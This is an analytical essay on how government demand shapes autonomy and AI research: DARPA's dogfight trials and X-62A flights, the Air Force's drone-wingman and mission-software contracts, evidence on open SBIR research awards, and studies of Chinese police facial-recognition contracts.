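Heron beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4 in the knockout final. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger lasted longer with each round but never scored a hit. If the two had been evenly matched, Banger would have lost all five fights about 3 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0.

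The simulation's rules suited software, though. Each program received its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor error. In a real fight, pilots and radars lose track of the enemy and misjudge distances. The organisers put similar information on Banger's headset display, so the software's advantage over him came from using it faster and more precisely. The perfect information matters more for the next step, because a program that has never had to search for its opponent has not learned how.

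Nobody fired a simulated bullet either. A program did damage whenever it kept its nose pointed within a narrow cone at an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away, at a rate of

*damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500.*

At 1,000 feet the rate is 0.8, four times the rate at 2,500 feet. This rewards a program for closing in and aiming accurately, and Heron specialised in accurate shots as the two aircraft flew at each other head-on. Under Air Force training rules, human pilots must not pass within 500 feet of another aircraft. Banger followed the rules at first, but the software had no rules to follow, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

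The trials showed that a small company with little defence experience could produce a program of this standard in less than a year. Software had beaten an expert before. Pope and colleagues trace research on automated air combat back to the 1950s, and cite an earlier program that defeated a weapons school graduate in one of the Air Force's own simulators. Their advance was software that worked the stick, rudder and throttle in an accurate model of the F-16, whereas most earlier learning programs had chosen from a menu of manoeuvres or flown in cruder simulations.

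### How a programme manager steers

A DARPA programme depends heavily on its manager, who picks a problem, pays several rival teams to work on it, sets the tests they must pass, and can drop a team or the whole idea when the tests go badly. Dan Javorsek, an Air Force officer with a doctorate, managed ACE from its announcement through the trials.

ACE had four parts: software for the dogfight, methods for measuring pilots' trust, ways of scaling up to battles with many aircraft, and real aircraft to fly. DARPA divided the work into three phases, from simulation to small drones to full-size jets, and scheduled the jets for 2023. In March 2020, Lockheed won a modest $10.6 million for the scaling work, according to The Washington Times (2020). DARPA (2020) reported that five teams won contracts that November for the dogfighting software: Heron, Boeing, EpiSci, physicsAI and Georgia Tech. The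 teams now had to manage fights of two aircraft against one and two against two.

Seven of the eight entrants in the trials got some part of ACE, counting Aurora through its parent Boeing. So the contest did little to weed out teams, some of which DARPA had hired before the final. The contest mainly attracted newcomers and got them all working on the same problem.

Erica Fuchs, who studies technology policy at Carnegie Mellon, gave the best-known account of this way of working in her 2010 paper *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*. She found that DARPA's microelectronics managers took ideas from leading researchers and connected people who had not been working together, instead of choosing a winning technology alone or leaving the choice to the market. Their support gave a line of research enough credibility for others to fund it, so DARPA could move on.

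DARPA did not invent the learning methods used in its *Air Combat Evolution* (ACE) programme. Its 2019 announcement opened with AI's victories at Go, poker and StarCraft, and officials wrote on the programme page that ACE would apply "existing" AI technologies to the dogfight. Javorsek redirected expertise that had developed around games. The scoring rule decided which skills were worth learning, much as the route list had in the desert races, and a contest that made programs search for their opponents would have produced different software.

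DARPA also reduced the number of software teams. Only two of the five teams from 2020, EpiSci and Heron, were among the industry partners on the flight tests by 2024. The drone-software company Shield AI had bought Heron in 2021.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA first planned to use L-39 training jets for the full-size flights, but the teams instead flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that engineers could change how it handles. Within a year of installing their programs, the teams flew them against crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to safety-critical software. The two sides began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

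Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but never needed to during the dogfights. This was the main result, because the Air Force had previously kept machine learning out of systems critical to an aircraft's safety. The flights showed that a machine-learning program could fly a fast jet close to another without breaking the safety rules, and that engineers could change it repeatedly between flights.

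The ACE tests did not show that the software would win a dogfight. The Air Force published no score, and the tests were flown with a person aboard, against a known opponent and without missiles. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that seeing ACE as a dogfighting project missed the point, because dogfighting was only "the problem to solve" so that testing could start.

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A while the software flew it, according to Johns Hopkins APL. The ride showed his trust in the software. It also signalled demand, because Kendall was by then buying drones that would need such software.

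### The order for drone wingmen

The Air Force calls those drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft. They are jet-powered, carry missiles and fly alongside crewed fighters, whose pilots give them tasks while onboard software handles functions such as navigation and manoeuvring. Kendall wanted each to cost about a third as much as an F-35, or some $30 million. In March 2023 he announced a planning figure of 1,000 drones, based on two for each of 500 advanced fighters.

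In January 2024 the Air Force gave design contracts to Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and in April it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft. Both already had designs to work from. General Atomics based its bid on the XQ-67A, an experimental aircraft it had built for an Air Force project on low-cost drones. Anduril, whose Air Force work began with a small research award, had in September 2023 bought a North Carolina company with a design called Fury. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes both histories.

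The regular budget alone gives a misleading picture of the drone wingman programme's funding in fiscal 2026. Early in 2025 the Air Force's published plan showed $495 million for that year and $8.9 billion over the five years to 2029. The Air Force then requested only $111 million in regular funding for 2026, more than three-quarters below the plan. But Congress had already voted about $678 million separately, in the 2025 budget reconciliation act, and it provided another $151 million in the regular budget, according to Defense Daily. The programme therefore had about $828 million, two-thirds more than planned, and more than four-fifths of it was one-time money.

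In April 2026 the Air Force first requested money to buy drone wingmen, as opposed to developing them. It asked for $996.5 million in fiscal 2027, plus $1.37 billion for research and development. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* estimates that the purchase money would cover about 40 aircraft if each cost a little under $25 million. Analysts cited by Military Times (2026) put the number closer to 30.

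On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies, four months ahead of schedule. It had invited all five original bidders to compete again and picked the same two. The goal is more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and about 1,000 eventually. At $25 million each, 150 aircraft would cost $3.75 billion, nearly four times the purchase money requested for 2027. That request had not become law by early December. The Air Force expects to place the production orders once Congress passes the budget, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). The counter-drone contracts of that September were also signed before the funding came through.

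Companies began investing before the Air Force awarded production contracts, which suggests they believed it intended to buy. Anduril announced a factory in Ohio in January 2025, seventeen months before the production contract, and General Atomics said on the day of the award that manufacturing was well under way. Northrop Grumman lost in 2024 but is testing an aircraft for later rounds. Nine firms have contracts for the next version, and *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman effort* (Novelly, 2026) reports that its concept phase could end by May 2027.

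The aircraft are still in testing. General Atomics' aircraft first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's that October (Ryan, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, 2026). In April 2026 a General Atomics aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, and the company resumed flights about six weeks later with a software fix. Both types have since fired a missile at a digital target and were due to join a large exercise in December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

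### Software sold separately

The Air Force decided to buy the aircraft and the software that flies their missions under separate contracts. This depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned set of rules for how mission software and an aircraft exchange information. The aircraft sends information and accepts commands in a standard form, so one firm's software can fly another firm's aircraft. The aircraft's own flight software still keeps it stable in the air, whichever mission software is in use.

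Without such rules, someone has to fit each program to each aircraft, so six software firms and two aircraft make 12 jobs. With a common interface, each firm and each aircraft maker does the work once, which makes eight. With ten types of aircraft, the figures would be 60 and 16. The interface saves less work than this in practice, because the Air Force still has to test every pairing it means to use, but the advantage grows as the fleet becomes more varied.

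The interface also opens the market to software firms that do not build aircraft. Without it, an aircraft maker would be the natural supplier of its own software, and these firms would have to persuade their competitors to let them in. Under the new rules, they can sell software for both aircraft, and perhaps more widely, because the Navy, the Marine Corps and the special operations forces have agreed to a common baseline that includes the architecture. A firm can therefore sell more while spending less on adapting its product.

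In July 2024 the Air Force picked five firms to develop the software (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*). It announced the next stage in June 2026 in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Six companies joined a pool from which the Air Force can buy software licences at any time over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for a first six-month round of work. The Air Force will fund one or two of these three for a second round and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful to the people who operate it.

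General Atomics builds one of the two aircraft and belongs to the pool, but it did not win a place in the funded round, so its aircraft will probably enter service with a competitor's software. That would rarely happen under an ordinary contract for a complete aircraft.

The arrangement has weaknesses. A firm that finishes second in 2027 keeps its place in the pool but has no promised sales, and investors may see that as little better than losing. The government also decides what the interface covers, so if it leaves out data that a better program would need, no supplier can offer that program until officials change the rules.

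### From the trials to the contract

Heron's path from the DARPA programme to the drone wingmen can be traced almost completely. Four days after the 2020 final, its vice president of research told Janes that the company wanted a bigger part in Skyborg, an Air Force project on cheap drones with autonomous software, where it had a minor subcontract. Shield AI bought Heron the next year and became a partner in the X-62A flights. In February 2026 the Air Force named Shield AI a software provider for the drone wingmen (Singsit, 2026, *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*), and in June it was one of the three funded firms. Shield AI had its own flight software before it bought Heron, so the wingmen's software is not simply a later version of the Heron program that beat Banger.

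Lockheed, the runner-up, also took part in the X-62A flights. It lost the aircraft contest in 2024 and is in the software pool but has no funded round. Anduril and Collins, the other two funded firms, took part in neither the trials nor the first ACE software contracts. Doing well in DARPA's contest evidently helped, but firms could get into the procurement without it.

### Push, pull and the order of events

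| Date | Research and tests | Air Force purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | DARPA announces ACE | — |
| August 2020 | Heron's program beats an F-16 pilot in simulation | Skyborg research already under way |
| November 2020 | DARPA funds five software teams | — |
| March 2023 | — | Kendall announces a planning figure of 1,000 drones |
| September 2023 | X-62A flies its first dogfight against a crewed F-16 | — |
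| January 2024 | — | Five companies win design contracts |
| April 2024 | Air Force announces the dogfights | Anduril and General Atomics win contracts for test aircraft |
| July 2024 | — | Five firms begin work on the software |
| June 2026 | — | Production contracts; six-firm software pool |
| Summer 2027 | — | Planned choice of main software supplier |

The Air Force acted before DARPA had finished its research. Kendall gave his figure of 1,000 six months before an AI program first fought a crewed aircraft in the air. But the Air Force's order did not prompt the research, because DARPA had started four years before Kendall gave that figure, and its first announcement described pilots commanding groups of cheap drones.

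DARPA and the Air Force also shared people and money. Javorsek was an Air Force officer on assignment to DARPA. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for much of the work on the X-62A, and in its version of the 2024 announcement one of its directors credited "multi-million dollar investments" with making the flights possible. The Congressional Research Service describes a decade of projects by DARPA and the Air Force as a pipeline that fed into the drone wingmen. The buyer in such a pipeline helps choose the research years before it buys anything, so it is hard to separate technology push from demand pull.

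The Air Force is also buying drones for a somewhat different problem from the one DARPA set. The trials were gun fights at close range, while the drones' first weapon is a missile that pilots usually fire from much farther away. ACE contributed experience in testing learned software in flight and a group of engineers who knew the problem. It probably also made the Air Force more confident in its decision, though Kendall had committed to it before the best evidence arrived. Anduril and Collins were already in the market, so the Air Force would probably have found software for its drones without ACE, but it would have known less about how far to trust learned software.

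Javorsek guessed in 2020 that putting even a perfect system into a combat jet such as the F-15 would take about ten years, and he expected uncrewed aircraft to get one first. Less than six years later, the Air Force contracted for uncrewed aircraft, while pilots still fly its crewed fighters.

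## Air Force research awards with and without a specified product

Anduril, which builds one of the Air Force's two drone wingmen, won its first US government contract in 2019, in a research competition that did not specify a product. The Air Force had begun holding such competitions a year earlier, while continuing to hold others that described exactly what it wanted. Officials judged both kinds in the same way, so economists could compare them. The study by Howell and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, is the best causal evidence available on how precisely a government should state its need.

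Both kinds of competition belong to Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme that requires federal agencies to spend part of their outside research money on small firms. A firm starts with a small Phase 1 award to test whether an idea could work, and can then apply for Phase 2, which pays for a prototype. Neither phase puts the technology into regular use, so a firm needs a separate contract from outside the programme to sell the finished product to the Pentagon.

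In a *conventional* topic, the Air Force names a product, such as a durable, affordable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In an *open* topic, a firm can propose any technology it thinks the Air Force could use. The firm then spends three months working out with a possible Air Force customer whether the technology would be useful, and writes a report.

The Air Force had reasons to try a new approach. In 1976, inventors outside the defence industry cited the patents of large defence contractors 17 percent more than the average patent in the same field and year. By 2019, they cited those patents 60 percent less than average. Policymakers also worried about "SBIR mills", firms that lived on repeated small research awards and never sold a product.

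### Comparing firms on either side of the award line

Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because officials try to pick the better firms, which would probably do better even without an award.

1. Three government evaluators score each proposal independently, on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects.
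2. Officials add up the scores and fund the best proposals until the money runs out. The budget therefore sets the award line, and no single evaluator can choose who lands above it.
3. The researchers number the firms outwards from the line. The lowest-scoring winner is 1 and the highest-scoring loser is −1.
4. They follow every firm to January 2023 and look for a jump in its fortunes at the line, giving more weight to firms close to it.

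Firms did not bunch just above the cutoff for an award, as they would have if evaluators had pushed favourites over it. Firms on the two sides also had similar histories. On at least one of the three scores, 81 percent of applicants were either winners who scored below the best loser or losers who scored above the worst winner.

The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 entered 328 conventional topics and 1,056 entered six open ones. The researchers estimated the effects of both kinds of award in one equation:

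*outcome = b × (won) + c × (won an open topic) + adjustments for rank, score and topic.*

The effect of a conventional award is *b*, and that of an open award is *b + c*. For later military contracts, *b* was −8.6 percentage points and *c* was 20.0, so an open award raised a firm's chance of such a contract by 11.4 points.

| Outcome by January 2023 | Average, all applicants (%) | Effect of conventional award (points) | Effect of open award (points) |
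|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6 | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2 | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2 | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6 | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1 | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Conventional awards had no positive effect on contracts, venture capital or patents. They raised only a firm's chance of winning more SBIR awards, and this repeat winning was what worried policymakers. The estimate is uncertain in the main sample, but the effect also appears in 14,743 conventional proposals from 2003 to 2016, where an award raised the chance by 5.7 percentage points, against an average of 24.1 percent. Those earlier awards did not increase contracts or venture capital either, so the poor results for conventional awards are unlikely to be caused by open topics drawing away the good projects.

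The sizes of the effects in the table are much less certain than their directions. Within its margin of error, the 20-point gap between open and conventional awards in later contracts could be anywhere from about 1 point to 39, and part of the gap comes from a negative conventional estimate that may be zero. All the evidence on open awards comes from six competitions. In a March 2023 draft, which used a broader sample of about 3,200 firms, Howell and colleagues estimated the effect on contracts at 9.8 points and the effect on venture capital at 6 points, half the later figure.

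### Openness, or the firms it attracts

Nearly 10 percent of applicants to open topics already had venture capital, against 2 percent for conventional topics, and more of them came from San Francisco, Boston and New York. The study design accounts for differences in quality by comparing firms only with rivals in the same competition. But an award may still do more for a start-up than for an established contractor. If so, the Air Force could have got the same results by inviting start-ups to compete for named products.

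When Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age, size and field (using 25 technology classes), the gap in later contracts shrank only from 20.0 points to 18.6. The gap was largest among older firms and those with more than about five employees. For venture capital, by contrast, the whole advantage of open awards came from firms younger than about four years.

They also looked at 507 firms that had applied for conventional topics before 2018 and later entered an open one. For these firms, an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by 16.4 percentage points and of a patent by 11.2. The effect on venture capital was about half as large as in the main sample and statistically uncertain.

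The most direct test compared looser and more specific topics within the conventional programme. Software converted the summary of each proposal into a list of numbers representing its vocabulary, and the study used these to measure how widely the proposals in each topic differed. A topic was specific if its proposals were alike, as when fourteen firms all proposed versions of the same coating. Among 19,494 conventional proposals since 2003, winning in the loosest third of topics raised a firm's chance of a patent by 7.4 percentage points more than winning in the others. The difference was similar for patents that other inventors often cited. The measure is based on what firms proposed, not on what officials wrote, so a topic may count as loose because an unusual mix of firms applied.

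Military contracts rose 6.2 points more in the looser topics than in the tight ones, but the difference was a statistically insignificant 4.0 points after adjustment for firm and field. The gain in contracts from open awards may therefore come as much from the search for a customer as from the freedom to choose a product. An open award requires the firm to look for an Air Force customer, while most conventional topics came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which is not the eventual buyer. The evidence that openness itself matters is stronger for patents.

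### What a small award promises

Open Phase 1 awards had a larger effect than conventional ones, even though an open award paid about $50,000 and a conventional one $150,000. Howell and colleagues base their explanation on Belenzon and Cioaca's view that government research contracts carry an unwritten promise of later orders. A conventional award carries some of that promise, but for a product that may have only one user. With an open award, a firm can show the Pentagon something that officials did not know existed, or did not know they could use, and can then tell investors that a very large customer is interested.

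In the firm's calculation from the first section, the value in other markets already covers most of the research cost, and the award raises the chance that the government buys. Two other results fit this account. About half of the later contracts came from parts of the military other than the Air Force, and the advantage of open awards was larger among firms outside aerospace and defence, which already had other customers. Howell and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Che, Iossa and Rey, who argue that the best reward for an unsolicited idea is the contract to supply it, which implies that a cash prize like DARPA's would be less effective.

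Their example of a newcomer is Anduril, founded in 2017. Between its 2019 award and the end of 2023, it won at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command. This is weak evidence that the award led to the contracts, because investors had backed Anduril from the start and nobody can compare it with an identical company that narrowly lost.

An award may succeed without changing much of a firm's research. Aevum, a smaller firm that designs rockets launched in flight from a drone, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. Two months is too short to develop a rocket, so the Air Force was buying work that Aevum already had under way. The study counts this as a success, and it is one if the aim is to bring technology into military use. But the study counts any later defence contract of more than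 $50,000 as a success, whether or not it is related to the research that the award paid for.

Open awards therefore seem mainly to change whom a firm sells to, though the patents suggest some change in what firms invent as well. Winners did not file more patent applications than losers but had more granted, which the researchers take as a sign that winners were doing more than extra paperwork. The researchers found no clear effect on how often other inventors cited the patents, perhaps because too little time had passed.

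### How far the result carries

The study covers small firms doing unclassified work, so its findings may not apply to large contractors such as Lockheed Martin or to secret programmes. The method is most reliable for firms near the award line, but this limit matters less because the effect was about the same for the top 15 percent of winners and when the researchers kept only the two firms on each side of the line. One of the four authors, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, and another, Sabrina Howell, was an unpaid government employee for the research. Their access to confidential scores made the study possible.

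For autonomy, a larger problem is that the winning products are dual-use. An open topic favours a firm that can adapt something it already sells, so it suits obstacle-avoidance software for warehouse vehicles better than software that picks targets for a missile. The main results adjust for technology class but don't report it separately, so there is no figure for drones or autonomous software. Venture investors have also put far more money into defence firms since 2019, and an award that once persuaded them may now have little effect on their decisions.

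Comparing winners with losers also misses any effect of the announcement itself, because every firm in a conventional topic read the same call. If the call had persuaded all of them to spend a month on silver paint, the comparison would show no effect. Measuring the announcement's effect requires knowing which firms answer a call and how much they have to change their work to do so.

### What it costs to move a scientist

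Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) answered this question for medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let most scientists propose their own projects, but it also set money aside for calls on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they mostly used these calls to fund areas where they had no active grants. Congress also sometimes requested calls on particular diseases. The calls are a better test of steering than most defence announcements because officials were not just asking for work that scientists were already eager to do.

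Myers measured how close each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, with the method that the PubMed database uses to suggest related articles. He then took some 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call and estimated

*chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money on offer + d × expected number of rivals.*

The ratio of *b* to *c* measures how much more money it takes to get a scientist to change subject. On average, a scientist applied to about 5.5 calls in 10,000. In one version of the estimate, a call one standard deviation closer to the scientist's own work added 17.5 to that figure, while a pot of money one standard deviation larger added 4.1. (Standard deviation measures how widely values are spread.) Scientists mostly answered calls for work close to what they were already doing. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*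 (2020), being among the closest 1 percent of scientists to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile.

Shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, a small change, took a fourfold increase in expected funding. In Myers's example, a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need that increase to work on a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV instead of a dengue vaccine. The abstract of his 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the cost as an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, calculated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change subject by 30 percent, more than any of the NIH's common grants pays. A typical funding call was worth $2 million to $3 million in total.

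Myers found that winning the money led scientists to publish more, and closer to the requested subject. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. His accounts of how long the effects last differ. In the 2019 article they fade after four to five years, but in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, Myers (2023) says that the changes persist. Such calls are expensive, but in the published paper Myers found that they attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

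The Air Force's awards look tiny beside these sums. About half of the proposals for open topics won $50,000, and about one in six of those for conventional topics won $150,000, so the expected award per application was roughly $24,000 for open topics and $26,000 for conventional ones. Firms that reached Phase 2 received about $830,000 more on average. Firms may respond to money differently from professors, and they may also hope for a production contract. Still, no sensible manager would retrain a team of engineers for that amount. A conventional topic probably attracts firms that already work on something close to the product, while an open topic doesn't require a firm to change direction at all. If so, the Air Force has mostly used its research awards to fund technology that firms were already working towards, and has done little to change what they work on.

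### The programme in 2026

Howell and colleagues report that the Air Force planned to spend 80% of its SBIR budget on open topics. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR programme to run at least one open topic a year.

Lawmakers then let the whole programme's legal authority lapse on 30 September 2025, and President Trump signed a renewal only on 13 April 2026. The lapse froze billions of dollars across several agencies, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). The renewal runs to September 2031, the longest extension the programme has had, which should make its promises more credible.

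The new terms bear on both problems that led to open topics. From fiscal 2027, every agency must limit how many proposals one firm can submit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), which should constrain the SBIR mills. Agencies can also make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million to firms that have already won a Phase 2 award. The U.S. Congress's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026) requires the firm to match the award with an equal amount of new money from elsewhere. For Pentagon awards, at least a fifth of the match must come from the department's other funds, and a senior acquisition official must commit to putting the product into the department's multi-year budget plan. Officials must therefore put in writing part of the promise that Belenzon and Cioaca found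 companies inferring. Lawmakers did not mention open topics in the new law.

The Air Force awards about 1,400 of these small-business contracts a year, worth more than $1.4 billion, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization* (2026). AFWERX, the office that manages them, still runs both kinds of competition. It now calls the conventional kind the "Specific Topic", and each one has a known Air Force customer, according to AFWERX's *Specific Topic*. If the lack of a customer held back the conventional awards of 2017 to 2019, the new ones may do better.

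Firms have to choose between the two kinds of award. After the renewal, AFWERX (2026) was asked whether companies should prioritise the open topic or "align tightly to autonomy". The results from 2017 to 2019 favour the open topic for a company with a commercial product to adapt, but are much less useful to a company whose software only an air force would buy.

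## Chinese police contracts and facial-recognition software

The clearest measurement of how government purchasing changes what AI firms build comes from Chinese police contracts for facial-recognition software. The software is used for surveillance, not to control autonomous machines, but the contracts are relevant to autonomy research because they give firms data as well as money, and companies building drones and driverless vehicles also need data.

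In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether firms that gained access to more police video later made more software, including software for private customers. Engineers train facial-recognition programs on large numbers of faces seen from different angles. Chinese police forces collect such images through street cameras on a scale that no private firm can match. In August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The buyers were police and other domestic security offices, not the Chinese military, which publishes its own requests.

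### Contracts, cameras and software registrations

The researchers matched about three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software. Of these firms, 919 won their first government contract from a security office. Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the researchers could count each firm's products. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a program to sort the rest by whether the intended customer was government, commercial or unclear.

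No record exists of how much video a police force hands over, so the researchers used surveillance camera density as a proxy. For each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, they calculated how many high-resolution cameras per person the authorities had bought before the contract. Denser camera coverage films the same people more often, which makes better training data. A contract counts as *data-rich* if its prefecture had more cameras per person than the median, and as *data-scarce* otherwise.

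A contract also brings a firm money, reputation and contacts. To separate these from the data, the researchers used a triple-difference comparison.

1. They counted the software each firm had registered by the end of every half-year, before and after its first police contract, and measured the change.
2. They removed the growth that all the firms shared in each half-year, which might come from national AI subsidies, for example.
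3. They subtracted the remaining growth of firms with data-scarce contracts from that of firms with data-rich ones.

The result measures the effect of additional video if the two groups would otherwise have grown at about the same pace, as they had before their contracts.

| Time since first police contract | Commercial products added, data-scarce | Further commercial products, data-rich | Government products added, data-scarce | Further government products, data-rich |
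|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After three years, a firm with a data-rich contract had added 7.7 commercial products, compared with 5.8 for a firm with a data-scarce one. The difference of 1.9 products, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9, is about 20 percent of what firms had made before their contracts. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 52 percent.

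The commercial gain came slowly, mostly in the third year. At eighteen months the estimated gain was only half a product and could easily have been zero, so someone who checked on these firms then would have concluded that the extra data hardly mattered.

The extra video accounts for about a quarter of the 7.7 commercial products. The other three-quarters may come from the money and reputation that any police contract brings, or police forces may have chosen firms that were about to expand anyway.

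### Why police work led to software for shops

A police contract could just as well have reduced a firm's commercial output, because it ties up engineers. The study's model of the firm comes down to this:

*change in commercial software = gain from reusing the data + gain from learning to handle large datasets − loss from moving staff to the police job − loss from using less private data.*

An engineer working on the police system cannot work on a commercial product at the same time, but the firm can use the same data for both. Software that follows a face from one street camera to the next can also follow a shopper through a store. The firm may not need to keep the video, because much of what a model learns from it carries over to the commercial product.

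Firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and managing data, so some of the gain probably came from learning. But when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for how much of this software each firm had made before its contract, the commercial result barely changed. They conclude that reusing the data, or models trained on it, has a separate effect. They inferred this from camera numbers and never observed a firm putting police video into a commercial product.

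The bidding supports the view that firms value the data. More firms bid on data-rich contracts, and they offered lower prices. They seem to have accepted less money in exchange for access to video. In the firm's calculation from the first section, such data raises the value in other markets, so a government with little money can still attract firms by offering data.

These contracts led firms to produce more software and shifted the mix towards government products, which grew by a larger proportion than commercial ones. In the working-paper version, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) modelled the economic consequences and found that a surveillance state's demand for AI may unintentionally speed up growth while distorting the direction of innovation and drawing resources away from other work.

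### Protests as a source of demand

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used local political unrest as a source of demand that the firms had not caused, much as Acemoglu and Linn had used population ageing. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database built on news reports. Police in places with more unrest bought more facial-recognition software in the following quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations.

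Unrest might be more common in fast-growing cities where AI firms also do well, so the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Thunder or heavy rain can influence whether people gather on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere. Local weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, so they combined it with unrest elsewhere in the country. Unrest predicted this way also increased purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

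Firms whose first police contract came just after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the ten were commercial. The increase of about ten is much larger than the 1.9 in the earlier paper because it measures the total effect of winning a police contract on all kinds of software, while the earlier figure isolates the effect of additional video on commercial software.

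Winning any government contract in a troubled city might help a firm, so the researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, in the same places. Police contracts still led to about ten more products than the others did. In one version that adjusted for firm size and contract value, the gap fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers object that this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, since the money is one way a contract helps.

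Firms without contracts did not lose out, and some seem to have gained. This suggests that police demand increased total production of facial-recognition software instead of shifting it between firms, though the engineers may have come from other fields.

The software also helped the police limit protest. Where they had already bought more of it, weather that usually favours protest led to less protest, by about a quarter for each standard deviation of past purchases. Police with that experience are likely to buy again. Chinese facial-recognition firms therefore had less reason to worry about future demand than the wind-power inventors Nemet studied, who doubted that government support would last.

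### Objections to the findings

Police forces did not award contracts at random. Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had already made more software, about 27 products against 21 for the other firms. The first paper is inconsistent about their capital, which is higher than the other firms' in its summary statistics ($35 million against $20 million) but much lower in a footnote ($13 million against $61 million). The method removes any fixed difference between firms, and the result also held when the researchers adjusted for age, capital and earlier output, when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts from a firm's home province, where it might have political connections. They could not fully rule out that firms planning to expand sought out the police forces with the most cameras. Such firms would look like the others until they won the contract.

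Counting software is a rough way to measure innovation, because a minor application for a car park counts as much as a major advance in recognition. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new products and major versions, or only software that recognises faces in video, which is technically harder. The program that sorted software by intended customer was correct only about 72 percent of the time, so some products counted as commercial may have been for the government. Stricter sorting rules did not change the result.

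Even a perfect count of new products would not show that the capabilities frontier had moved. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to "AI-tocracy" that the new products are generally small inventions. As evidence of quality, they report that a police contract issued after unrest tripled the likelihood that a firm would begin exporting. But they found only 176 export deals among the 7,837 firms, and their main source for these deals lists sales of surveillance technology to foreign governments, which may choose a product for its price or for diplomatic reasons.

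All the evidence comes from one industry in one country, whose government also subsidised AI in other ways. China's police had unusually large camera networks, and firms there may have faced fewer legal limits on reusing the video than firms elsewhere. In a country with stricter privacy law, the same contract might provide money but very little data.

### Combat footage as training data

Armies also hold data that private firms cannot collect. The war in Ukraine has produced the largest known example, and in January 2026 the Ukrainian government began opening it to developers through Brave1 Dataroom, a secure system built on software from the American company Palantir (Gosselin-Malo 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using the system (Hubina 2026, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data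 via Brave1 Dataroom*).

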